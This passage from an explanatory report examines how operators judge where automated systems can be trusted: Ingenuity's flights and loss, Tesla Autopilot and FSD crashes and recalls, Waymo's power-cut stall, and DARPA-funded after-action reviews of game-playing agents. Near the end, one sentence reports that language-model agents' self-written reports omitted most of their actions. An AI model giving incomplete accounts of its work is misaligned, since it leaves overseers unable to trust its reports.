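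The team first spun the rotors on the ground at 2,800 revolutions per minute, slightly faster than it planned to fly, and found no harmful vibrations. A ground test cannot reproduce the loads of flight, so the team next planned a brief hop at 2,700. Three days later, an automatic check before take-off found two of the small motors that tilt the blades oscillating by about one degree, and the software cancelled the flight. NASA's *2,800 RPM Spin a Success, but Flight 14 Delayed to Post Conjunction* (2021) reports that the motors passed two more checks. The team suspected wear, or an unusual resting position of the rotor after the ground test. Mars was about to pass behind the Sun, which gave the engineers several weeks to study the data. They flew the hop on 24 October, and Ingenuity never exceeded 2,700 revolutions per minute in flight.

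This is *stepwise enlargement* of the tested conditions. The operator changes one condition, tests it where a failure would do least harm, and examines the data before using the new setting on a mission. Past success helps to justify the next step, but the changed condition still has to be tested. For example, thirteen successful flights in denser air could not show whether the rotors would vibrate at a higher speed.

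### A dead sensor in winter

Dust and shorter days forced the next extension in May 2022. They left Ingenuity with about 68% charge at sunset, but it needed at least 70% to keep its electronics powered overnight, so the electronics began cooling to about −80 °C each night. The engineers had tested only some components at such temperatures and could not predict whether the rest would survive, according to NASA's *Ingenuity Adapts for Mars Winter Operations*. Before trying to fly again, they copied the important flight logs to the rover so they would still have the data if they lost the helicopter.

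During checks for the next flight, engineers found that the inclinometer had stopped working. This sensor measured the direction of gravity before take-off, and the navigation software used the measurement to work out how far the helicopter was tilted. The inertial measurement unit could supply the same information less accurately. Before Ingenuity reached Mars, engineers had written software to make this substitution, as Grip explains in NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction*. It intercepted the failed sensor's meaningless data and inserted replacement values in the same format, so the navigation software needed no other change.

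The team judged the loss of accuracy acceptable and planned checks of the new software and a short flight to keep Ingenuity within radio range of the rover. Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022) reports that controllers validated the repair before that flight. Someone who saw only the navigation software's inputs would not have known that one sensor was replacing another. That was safe here because the flight planners had made the substitution themselves.

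### The last flight

Even after these changes, Ingenuity still needed visible features on the ground. By late 2023 it had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few rocks. On 22 December, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of such terrain the helicopter had flown over. SpaceNews reported that Brown later said the navigation had been "starting to struggle", though its performance was still within the range of earlier flights. On 6 January 2024, Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing after 35 seconds of a planned 124. Ingenuity hit the sand moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the speed it was built to withstand, but it seemed undamaged.

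Flight 72, on 18 January, was a vertical hop to 12 metres. The team wanted to check the helicopter and find out exactly where it had landed on its previous flight. Ingenuity began its descent after 19 seconds, and about a second later the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Pictures later showed severe damage to the rotor blades.

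In The Space Review's *The ingenuity of technology demos*, Grip explains why bland ground causes trouble. The software keeps the features that agree with one another and discards the rest. With only a few features, there may be no reliable majority, and the software can follow the wrong ones. The inertial measurement unit cannot solve this on its own, because it measures changes in speed and so carries forward any error already in the estimate.

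JPL announced its investigation's findings in December 2024, ahead of a full technical report, and concluded that the lack of texture was the most likely cause. In this account, Ingenuity hit a slope while moving sideways too fast, and the sudden tilt bent the spinning blades until they snapped. Grip told CBS News (*Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*) that no blade had touched the ground, contrary to the team's first suspicion. Engineers could not rule out that the blades broke just before landing because of fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71. The navigation failure is better established than the way the blades broke, because it appears in the data sent during the flight.

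### Why the team flew again

The team knew before Flight 72 that the terrain violated an assumption. Digital Trends' *NASA's Mars helicopter forced to cut short latest flight* quotes a public message from 10 January in which JPL attributed the early end of Flight 71 to sand with few or no rocks. It was harder to know how little texture was too little. In 2021 Grip had listed sand ripples among the features the camera could recognise, and Flight 9 had successfully crossed a region of them. The planners' usual preference for smooth, flat ground, which was safer to land on, may have made the problem more likely, because smooth ground tends to have fewer features.

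Ingenuity's long record was little help in estimating the risk of its 72nd flight. After 71 independent flights without a loss, a common statistical rule puts the risk of losing the helicopter on the next one below about 3/71, or 4%, with 95% confidence, but only if that flight resembles the earlier ones. The relevant record was two flights over this kind of sand. The navigation system had trouble on one, and the other ended with a landing at five times the permitted speed.

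The team probably saw a short hop as a cautious way to resume flying. One had gone well after the emergency landing on Flight 53, but that landing followed a timing fault, while Flight 71's trouble came from the ground below. Keeping Flight 72 short limited the distance over which heading errors could grow, but it didn't remove the main danger, which was landing on the sand.

The decision was still reasonable. A flight out of the area would also have had to begin over the sand, and a helicopter that stayed put could do little except send back weather data. Perseverance's main scientific work did not depend on Ingenuity. Under the deployment rule, even a modest chance of success justifies flying when there is so little to lose. William Pomerantz, who led AeroVironment's part of the project, had asked colleagues whether they would rather retire the helicopter or push it until it failed. He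 writes in The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity* that the overwhelming majority wanted to keep pushing.

In its message of 10 January, JPL described Flight 71's landing as successful and did not mention the helicopter's sideways speed. If the team had not yet worked out that speed, it may have underestimated the risk of another landing, and studying the data for longer would have had little downside. Better information might have changed the plan for the hop, even if the team had still decided to fly.

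### What a field operator would lack

Ingenuity's operators had detailed logs and could interpret them. After Flight 6, they traced the helicopter's violent tilting to a single lost camera image. In the Gulf War, US commanders declined to attach data recorders to their Patriot batteries. Even with recordings, a crew would have needed a specialist to find the clock error. The operator of a commercial robot may have no access to its logs, or may get them in a form only the manufacturer can interpret.

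Ingenuity's team had days or weeks between flights. A field operator may have as long to prepare a deployment, even if the crew then has only a minute to act, as in the Tornado case.

Expertise is the hardest of these advantages to replace. JPL's engineers knew about the flat-ground assumption because they had made it, and they could rewrite the software when the assumption no longer held. Most field operators don't know what their system assumes and can't rewrite its software. They would need the designers to write down the important assumptions, with limits that operators can check, such as how steep the ground may be or how many features the camera must see.

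A field operator may also be unable to risk the kind of failures that Ingenuity's team learned from. No one was on board or underneath, and NASA had accepted from the start that it might lose the helicopter. Patriot's operators could not test an uncertain setting on real air traffic. They could have experimented in simulations or on a test range, but only if someone had known to include a friendly aircraft that did not answer the identification signal.

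## Driving systems outside their intended conditions: Tesla and Waymo

Companies that build driving systems already write down the conditions in which a system should work, called its *operational design domain*. Tesla sells driver assistance to car owners and largely leaves them to decide whether to stay within those conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis and makes that decision for its whole fleet. Both companies' cars have had problems at the edge of their intended conditions, but for different reasons.

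### Writing and enforcing the limits

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the definitions that most of the industry uses. Under those definitions, an operational design domain can restrict the place, weather and time of day, and require certain kinds of road or traffic. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the conditions into scenery (such as the type of road), environment (such as fog) and moving elements (such as other traffic).

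A limit is most useful if someone can check it. If a system is limited to controlled-access highways, which traffic joins and leaves only by ramps, a driver can recognise the type of road and software can look it up on a map. A limit of "good visibility" is much vaguer unless the designers add a distance.

Keeping the car within the conditions it was designed for is a separate task. A driver can switch the system off in fog, and software can prevent it from starting on unsuitable roads. Fog and glare are harder for software to handle because it may have to assess visibility using the same cameras that these conditions impair. Remote staff can call cars back from an area if they learn of the problem in time.

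The level of automation determines who is available for this job. Tesla's driver assistance is SAE Level 2, so a driver must supervise it constantly. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, so nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, and the company must enforce every limit through software and remote staff.

### Where owners use Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended that Tesla and several other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla told the board that these limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the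 driver determines where it is acceptable to use them.

In a similar crash in July 2023, a Tesla Model Y hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, according to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls in the US. Later in 2023, Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways", except when it works with a separate feature for city streets. A highway with cross traffic does not fit that description, so the driver was apparently outside the stated limit, and the software had not prevented it.

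NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators set aside 489 of them, mostly because they lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not on. They sorted the other 467 as follows:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
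| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched Autosteer off by accident | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes killed a total of 14 people. The poor-grip crashes are the clearest case of use outside the intended conditions, since NHTSA notes that Tesla advised against using the system in such conditions. The agency concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

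The drivers in the frontal crashes usually had the hazard in plain view. NHTSA could measure how long it had been visible in 109 cases. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

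These figures come only from crashes, so they leave out every time a driver noticed the hazard and braked, and they cannot show how attentive Autopilot's users usually are. But the drivers who crashed had met the criteria Tesla's cars use to check that drivers are engaged, so as far as they could tell from the car, they were supervising it properly.

NHTSA partly blames Autopilot's design for drivers' overtrust. Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched Autosteer off, which gave drivers a reason not to intervene. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also objects to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. Competitors prefer words like "assist".

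An owner applying the deployment rule would want to know how often Autopilot crashes on the kind of road ahead. Even NHTSA could not calculate an overall crash rate, because Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The agency instead examined the circumstances of individual crashes, which were enough to show that many were avoidable, but not whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than driving without it.

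### The recall and its review

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 affected cars in December 2023, but wrote in its filing with NHTSA that it did so "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It described the driver as the operator of the vehicle, responsible for its movement at all times. Tesla's argument has some merit, since a driver can see the road and most owners could learn what a controlled-access highway is. But Tesla assumes that the system's design doesn't affect a driver's decision to use it, and NHTSA's evidence on steering and on the engagement checks suggests that it does.

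The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added checks on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways. It did not restrict Autosteer to those highways, although the safety board's recommendation would have required this.

By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the update works. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of the remedy after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars and getting worrying results in its own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

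### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also steers through city streets, but it is still a Level 2 system. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from its cars and rely on cameras alone. It added software to detect when camera visibility was too poor and warn the driver. Tesla is thus trying to enforce a visibility limit using the same cameras that poor visibility impairs.

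NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The agency found that the software had failed to detect the reduced visibility or had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla began developing an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes.

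An alert can fail to warn the driver even if the software detects the problem. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A quieter alert can make sense if frequent false alarms are teaching drivers to ignore it, but it is a poor choice for a driver who is looking elsewhere. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the changes and for any tests of how they affect drivers.

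In the same letter, NHTSA lists public statements about the system and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla writes "Drives for You" on its website, with a footnote in smaller print that the driver must supervise. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that visibility was impairing the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency does not show that any of them had read these statements, but reading them would have given an owner less reason to switch the system off in fog.

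NHTSA began this investigation in October 2024 with four crashes. In March 2026 it moved to a fuller engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars and added six more recent incidents. In a July 2026 letter, it asked Tesla which poor-visibility conditions the software cannot recognise, and how long passes between detection, alert and disengagement. An owner would need the same answers in a simpler form. Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and NHTSA does not appear to have reached a finding since. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where one of the systems was reportedly on. That does not establish that the system caused them, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to check.

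### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A Waymo passenger chooses a destination but has no say in how the car drives. Waymo's managers are the operators because they decide where the fleet can go and when to withdraw it. They also employ staff for *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere answers a query sent by the car while its software keeps driving.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

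Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car sometimes first sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The fleet got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the rule often worked. But the requests came in a "concentrated spike", the staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

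Waymo did not publish the number of requests or staff, but a hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Suppose one signal in ten prompted a request, making 700 in all, and each took a minute to answer. Spread evenly over ten hours, that is 70 minutes of work per hour, which a team of four could handle easily. If half the requests arrived in one hour, the team could answer only 240 of the 350. At the end of the hour, 110 cars would still be waiting, and the last would wait another 27 minutes.

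The stopped cars also make traffic worse, which may prompt more requests for remote assistance. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Answering the earliest request achieves little if that car is stuck behind another whose request came later.

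Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and found that they worked in smaller power cuts. Remote assistance therefore had design conditions of its own, because a small team was enough only while the cars needed help at different times. Each car could handle a dark signal, but the staff could not keep up with the requests when thousands of signals were dark at once. An operational design domain written for one car would not have shown this limit.

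Waymo paused the service when city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. It directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and coordinate further with the mayor's team.

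Fewer requests would shorten the queue but also remove a human check. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often staff told a car to do something different from what it had proposed, a figure Waymo has not published. If staff nearly always agreed with the car, the check was worth little and the delay was mostly waste. But if they often disagreed, Waymo would do better to hire more staff or withdraw cars sooner.

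What a car should do at a dark junction also depends on more than whether the power is out. In San Francisco, police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, so treating one as a four-way stop could have meant disobeying an officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo later recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, in November 2026, because they did not always stay stopped when police signalled them to. Waymo had already fixed the fault in software when it filed the recall.

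### Closed freeway lanes

A second recall on the same day covered Waymo cars that had been driving into closed freeway lanes, apparently without recognising that anything was wrong, which was almost the opposite of the problem during the power cut. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the shoulder.

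Remote staff can help only if the car sends a request or someone is watching it. During the power cut, the cars sent more requests than the staff could answer. When a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the mistake doesn't trigger a request. The car's map may not correct the mistake, because roadworks can close a lane that the map still shows as open.

California's motor vehicle department called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it from the state's freeways. According to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, two days before filing the recall. The company had no repair ready, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways, which narrowed the operational design domain for every car at once. Tesla could also restrict its cars by software, but has usually preferred to warn the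 driver.

Central control doesn't guarantee that a repair works. CBS News reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that Waymo had already issued a recall after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA is also examining whether a 2025 software recall stopped the cars from passing school buses displaying stop signs.

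### Who could use the information in time

A Tesla owner has plenty of time before a journey to learn that Autosteer is for controlled-access highways. But the limit may seem unimportant then, and the car often works well on other roads, so each uneventful trip gives the owner a reason to discount the instructions. When the limit does matter, the driver may have five seconds to see a lorry or, in glare, almost no warning. A better alert could help with poor visibility, while software could enforce the road restriction before the journey begins.

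Waymo's remote staff received much more specific messages, each about a particular car that needed an answer at a particular junction. They could act on these requests until the queue grew too long. More detail in each request would not have helped them and might have slowed them down. The managers were better placed to respond, because they could watch delays build across the fleet and had hours to act. It would have helped them to know how many requests the staff could handle at once, and to have a rule for withdrawing cars before the total reached that number.

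*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) recommends fitting explanations to the people who receive them. Patel (2026) takes the same approach in *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*. She interviewed 26 people, including drivers, first responders and lawyers, about crashes in which Autopilot switched off shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. She concluded that whether an explanation is adequate depends mainly on the recipient's situation and how they intend to use it. A lawyer may need to know why Autopilot switched off, while a driver setting out at night has more use for a warning that it may not stop for a parked fire engine.

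On 3 September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In those cars, Tesla can no longer rely on a driver to decide where the system is fit to use, so it now also has the kind of responsibility that Waymo has.

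## Reviewing a learned agent's past decisions to choose its future tasks

An operator can also review how a system handled one task before assigning the next. DARPA made this one of the two test problems in its explainable AI programme. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) described an operator who directs a drone or similar system through a series of simulated missions. The system learns its own policy, flies the missions and then explains its behaviour in a review, after which the operator decides which future tasks to delegate to it.

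The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, eleven teams built explainable systems, six of them for autonomous missions, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha write that an automatic score for explanations would be convenient, but that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps. The programme proposed five kinds of measure:

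| Measure | What an experiment would check |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as clear and useful? |
| Mental model | Do users understand single decisions and the system as a whole, know its strengths and weaknesses, and predict what it will do? |
| Task performance | Does the explanation improve users' decisions and results? |
| Trust | Do users trust the system appropriately and use it appropriately in future? |
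| Correctability (extra credit) | Can users identify and correct errors? |

A *mental model* is a person's understanding of how a system works. The programme expected good explanations to improve people's mental models, which would in turn lead to better decisions and more appropriate trust. But someone might understand every move an agent made in one game and still misjudge where else to use the agent.

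### Reward bars and saliency maps

One of the teams, at Oregon State University, worked with strategy games. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes the goal of the team's experiments as helping people decide when they would want an agent to play on their behalf.

For the first experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent control a tank surrounded by four quadrants. At each decision, the agent had to attack an object in one quadrant. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

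The agent had learned by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by points, over 30,000 games. For each situation *s* and possible action *a*, it estimated the future points it would earn, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and it chose the action with the highest estimate. The team split this estimate into six types of reward, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A separate neural network estimated each type, and the total was their sum:

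*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*).

*Reward bars* display the six parts for every action. Suppose the agent estimates that attacking one fort would gain 120 points from damage to enemies and lose 70 from damage to allies, while attacking another would gain 40 and lose 5. The totals are 50 and 35, so the agent attacks the first fort. The totals show which action the agent rates higher, and the bars also show that it is accepting much more expected harm to allies in return for a larger gain.

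A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the input that most affect an estimate. The team's software changed one property of an object, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30%, and then recalculated the estimate. The more the estimate changed, the brighter the object appeared on the map. The map can show that an estimate depends heavily on the tank's health, but it can't show whether the estimate should depend on it that much.

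One group of participants saw the bars, another saw the maps, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its actual choice and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. The bars seemed to contribute more than the maps, whose separate effect was not statistically significant. But no single explanation was best for predicting the agent's choices. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, the agent simply attacked the weakest enemy. People without explanations could guess this from the game, while some of those with both tried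 to consider everything they had seen.

Other decisions did need an explanation, though not always the same one. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, which surprised most participants. People who had seen the bars predicted this better at all three decisions where it mattered. But at another decision, everyone who saw only the bars was wrong, apparently because the agent's choice depended on its own health. A few people who also had the maps worked this out, but their group as a whole did no better than random guessing.

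More information also took longer to use. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, the longer account of the experiment, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) also report that people found the bars more mentally demanding than the maps. They suggest letting users call up an explanation when they need one.

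The bars showed large expected penalties for harming allies, even when the agent was attacking an enemy. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to training, when the agent explored the game by taking some actions at random, at a rate that fell from 90% to 10%. Some of these actions hit allies, and the learning method included the penalties in its estimates. The random actions stopped after training, but the estimates still allowed for them. This flaw matters for any operator moving a learned system from training into use.

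The bars displayed the agent's estimates accurately, but the estimates described conditions that no longer applied. Only eight participants noticed, all of whom had seen the bars, and they made up only about one in eight of those who had. An explanation of how the agent was trained would have made an operator more likely to notice.

### Showing the agent's predictions

The team suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent partly because it had no coherent model of the game. It was *model-free*, meaning it estimated the value of each action without predicting what would happen next. The team therefore built a *model-based* agent, which predicts the results of its actions and searches those predictions for the best action.

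This agent played a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce troops, and the troops fight along two lanes to destroy the opponent's bases. For each promising purchase and each likely reply by the opponent, one neural network predicted the state of the game in the next round. The agent repeated this for one more round, and another network then estimated the agent's chance of winning. These predictions form a *search tree*, which branches from the present situation into possible futures.

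Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, split 22 people into two groups of 11 to compare explanations with and without these futures. Both groups watched the same model-based agent, but for one group the researchers imitated a model-free agent by cutting off the tree below its first row of actions. Everyone therefore saw the same decisions, and any difference between the groups came from the display. The study can't show whether a real model-free agent would have been harder to understand.

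The researchers counted the written statements that drew on the explanation:

| Type of statement | Without predicted futures | With predicted futures |
|---|---|---|
| Observation about the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference from it | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw or of confusion | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people who saw the predicted futures made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 who did not see them. These counts measure how much people used the explanation, not how often they were right. People may have used the fuller explanation more because it contained more to discuss. The last category even includes remarks that the explanation was confusing.

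Participants' written descriptions of flaws are stronger evidence. Those who did not see the predicted futures could only disagree with the agent's strategy, for instance by asking why it had not spent all its money. Those who saw them could compare a prediction with the next round of the game, which takes some knowledge of the game but none of neural networks. One participant noticed that the agent had wrongly predicted the number of marines, a type of troop.

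The tree could also mislead users. In an earlier study of 11 people, some were certain that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying a particular base, although it looked only two rounds ahead. An operator who made the same mistake might give the agent a task that requires planning further ahead.

### The seven steps of After-Action Review for AI

The participants had to work out how to examine the agent as well as how the agent worked. The team thought a fixed procedure would help, and adapted one that the US Army had devised in the 1970s for reviewing soldiers' training exercises. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, set out seven steps for a facilitator and an *assessor*, the person who judges the agent:

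1. The facilitator explains the rules of the review and the situation.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor says what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, then sees the agent's explanation and considers the question again.
6. The assessor says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
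7. After the last decision, the assessor draws general lessons from the whole review.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review. The assessor must commit to an expectation before seeing the agent's choice, which makes it harder to accept whatever the agent did as reasonable. Most of the 11 people in this first study said the structure helped, and several said it kept their thinking organised or logical.

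In step 6, the researchers asked the operator's real question, whether to delegate, but they did so only in this first study. In the 22-person study they shortened the step to asking what the assessor would change, and the final experiment measured how well people found faults. Finding faults is easier to score, since the researchers know where the faults are, but it is only part of deciding what to delegate. An agent with a known fault may still be the best choice for a task that the fault does not affect.

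### How many faults people found

The final experiment, in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), involved 65 people who had played strategy games but never studied AI. All saw the same game and explanations, but only 33 followed the review procedure. The participants had to find errors in the agent's reasoning at two decisions, which together contained ten known faults. In one fault, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain its health, which the rules do not allow. In another, a small change in a purchase reduced the predicted chance of winning from above 99% to 0.1%.

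The researchers measured *recall*, the share of the ten faults that a person found, and *precision*, the share of a person's reports that identified real faults. Participants earned partial credit if they located a fault or described it properly, but not both.

| | With the review procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23% | 8% |
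| Precision | 18% | 12% |

The procedure helped people do better on every fault, but they still missed more than three-quarters of what there was to find. The team's summary of its research describes this result under the heading "High recall", which is true only in comparison with the group that did not use the procedure.

Khanna and colleagues also write that people using the procedure were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. That figure is an average *odds ratio*. The odds of finding a fault are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it, so an odds ratio can be much larger than a ratio of chances. On average, people using the procedure found 23.3% of the faults and people not using it found 8.0%, a ratio of about 2.9.

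Several features of the experiment made the task easier than a field operator's. The researchers told participants that the agent would lose and asked them to look for problems. They showed participants only a small part of the search tree, chosen to include every fault. The full tree could have 200 predicted situations after one round, because the agent considered up to 20 of its own actions and ten replies to each. The researchers also exaggerated nine of the ten faults, because people in pilot sessions rarely found the subtler ones. Nobody in the group without the procedure found the fault that was not exaggerated.

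Other features made the task harder, as participants had never seen the agent before and had only a two-hour session, including a long tutorial. A professional reviewer with several days and some practice might find many more faults. The group using the procedure spent longer on the task, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra time. The experiment also can't show which parts of the procedure mattered, because it tested several changes together, including extra questions, labels for the faults and a rule that people finish one row of the explanation before starting another.

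### Misleading cues

An agent can also succeed for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to find the right shelf by following a strip of tape on the floor. Its record in that warehouse could be perfect, yet it would fail in one without the tape. An operator reviewing its past decisions would want the explanation to reveal that it relies on the tape.

The reward bars and the search tree consist of numbers that the agent used to make its choice. A saliency map is an *after-the-fact* explanation, which separate software produces by probing the finished network. Anderson and colleagues describe an encouraging test of such maps by Greydanus and colleagues, who added "hint pixels" to the frames of a game. Some agents learned to watch only these pixels, and saliency maps helped people without AI training recognise these agents. But the hints were visible and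 did not belong in the game, so anyone who saw them highlighted had good reason to be suspicious.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reported less encouraging results for image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues replaced learned values inside a network with random ones, and some popular saliency methods still drew very similar maps, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned. This criticism does not apply to every method. The Oregon State software, which changed an object and recalculated the estimate, worked differently from the methods that failed.

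In their later paper, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on misleading cues they had planted, then tested whether several kinds of after-the-fact explanation would reveal those cues. The explanations were of little use to someone who did not already know which cue to look for.

Newer agents built on language models can write reports of what they did, but the reports examined in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* left out most of the agents' actions. The omitted actions could easily include the step where a cue mattered, so a reviewer looking for a hidden cue would do better to start from the log.

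After-the-fact explanations seem better at testing a suspicion than at raising one. The operator of the warehouse robot could form a suspicion by listing how the new mission will differ. If the new floor has no tape, an engineer could erase the tape from recorded images and check whether the robot's choices change. The Oregon State software ran the same kind of test when it removed a tank from the game and recalculated the agent's estimates.

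### From past decisions to a new mission

None of the Oregon State experiments sent an agent on a new mission after people had reviewed it. The closest evidence comes from the 124-person study, in which people predicted each choice before seeing the explanation for it, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions. Their predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions in any group, even though the game and the agent stayed the same. The later decisions may have been harder, which could have hidden some learning, but the result gives no reason to expect better predictions in an unfamiliar setting.

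Some lessons from a review should apply to new tasks better than others. The agent generally neglected enemy tanks, plausibly because none of its six types of reward was specific to tanks. An operator could reasonably expect the same neglect on a new map and avoid using the agent where tanks are the main threat. A single wrong prediction about the number of marines is much less informative, because it may depend on details of that round.

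A review also covers only situations the system has already encountered. The robot model ABot-M0 failed far more often once its camera moved, but a reviewer of the original runs would have found few failures to ask about. Similarly, if HAKUTO-R's software had never rejected a correct altitude reading in simulation, a reviewer of those simulations would have had no such decision to explain.

The earlier deployment example, with its threshold of 80%, gives a rough estimate of how much a review helps. Suppose half of the available agents have a fault that would cut their success rate on the new mission from 95% to 70%. Without a review, the operator expects a success rate of 82.5%, which is above the threshold, and sends whichever agent is available.

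If half of agents are faulty and a review finds the fault in 23% of those, it stops a bad mission in 11.5% of cases. Each of these missions would have lost 0.50 on average, so the review is worth about 0.06 per mission, compared with 0.25 for a perfect one. A review that finds nothing should reassure the operator only slightly, because it lowers the chance that the agent is faulty from 50% to about 44% and raises the agent's expected success rate from 82.5% to 84.1%.

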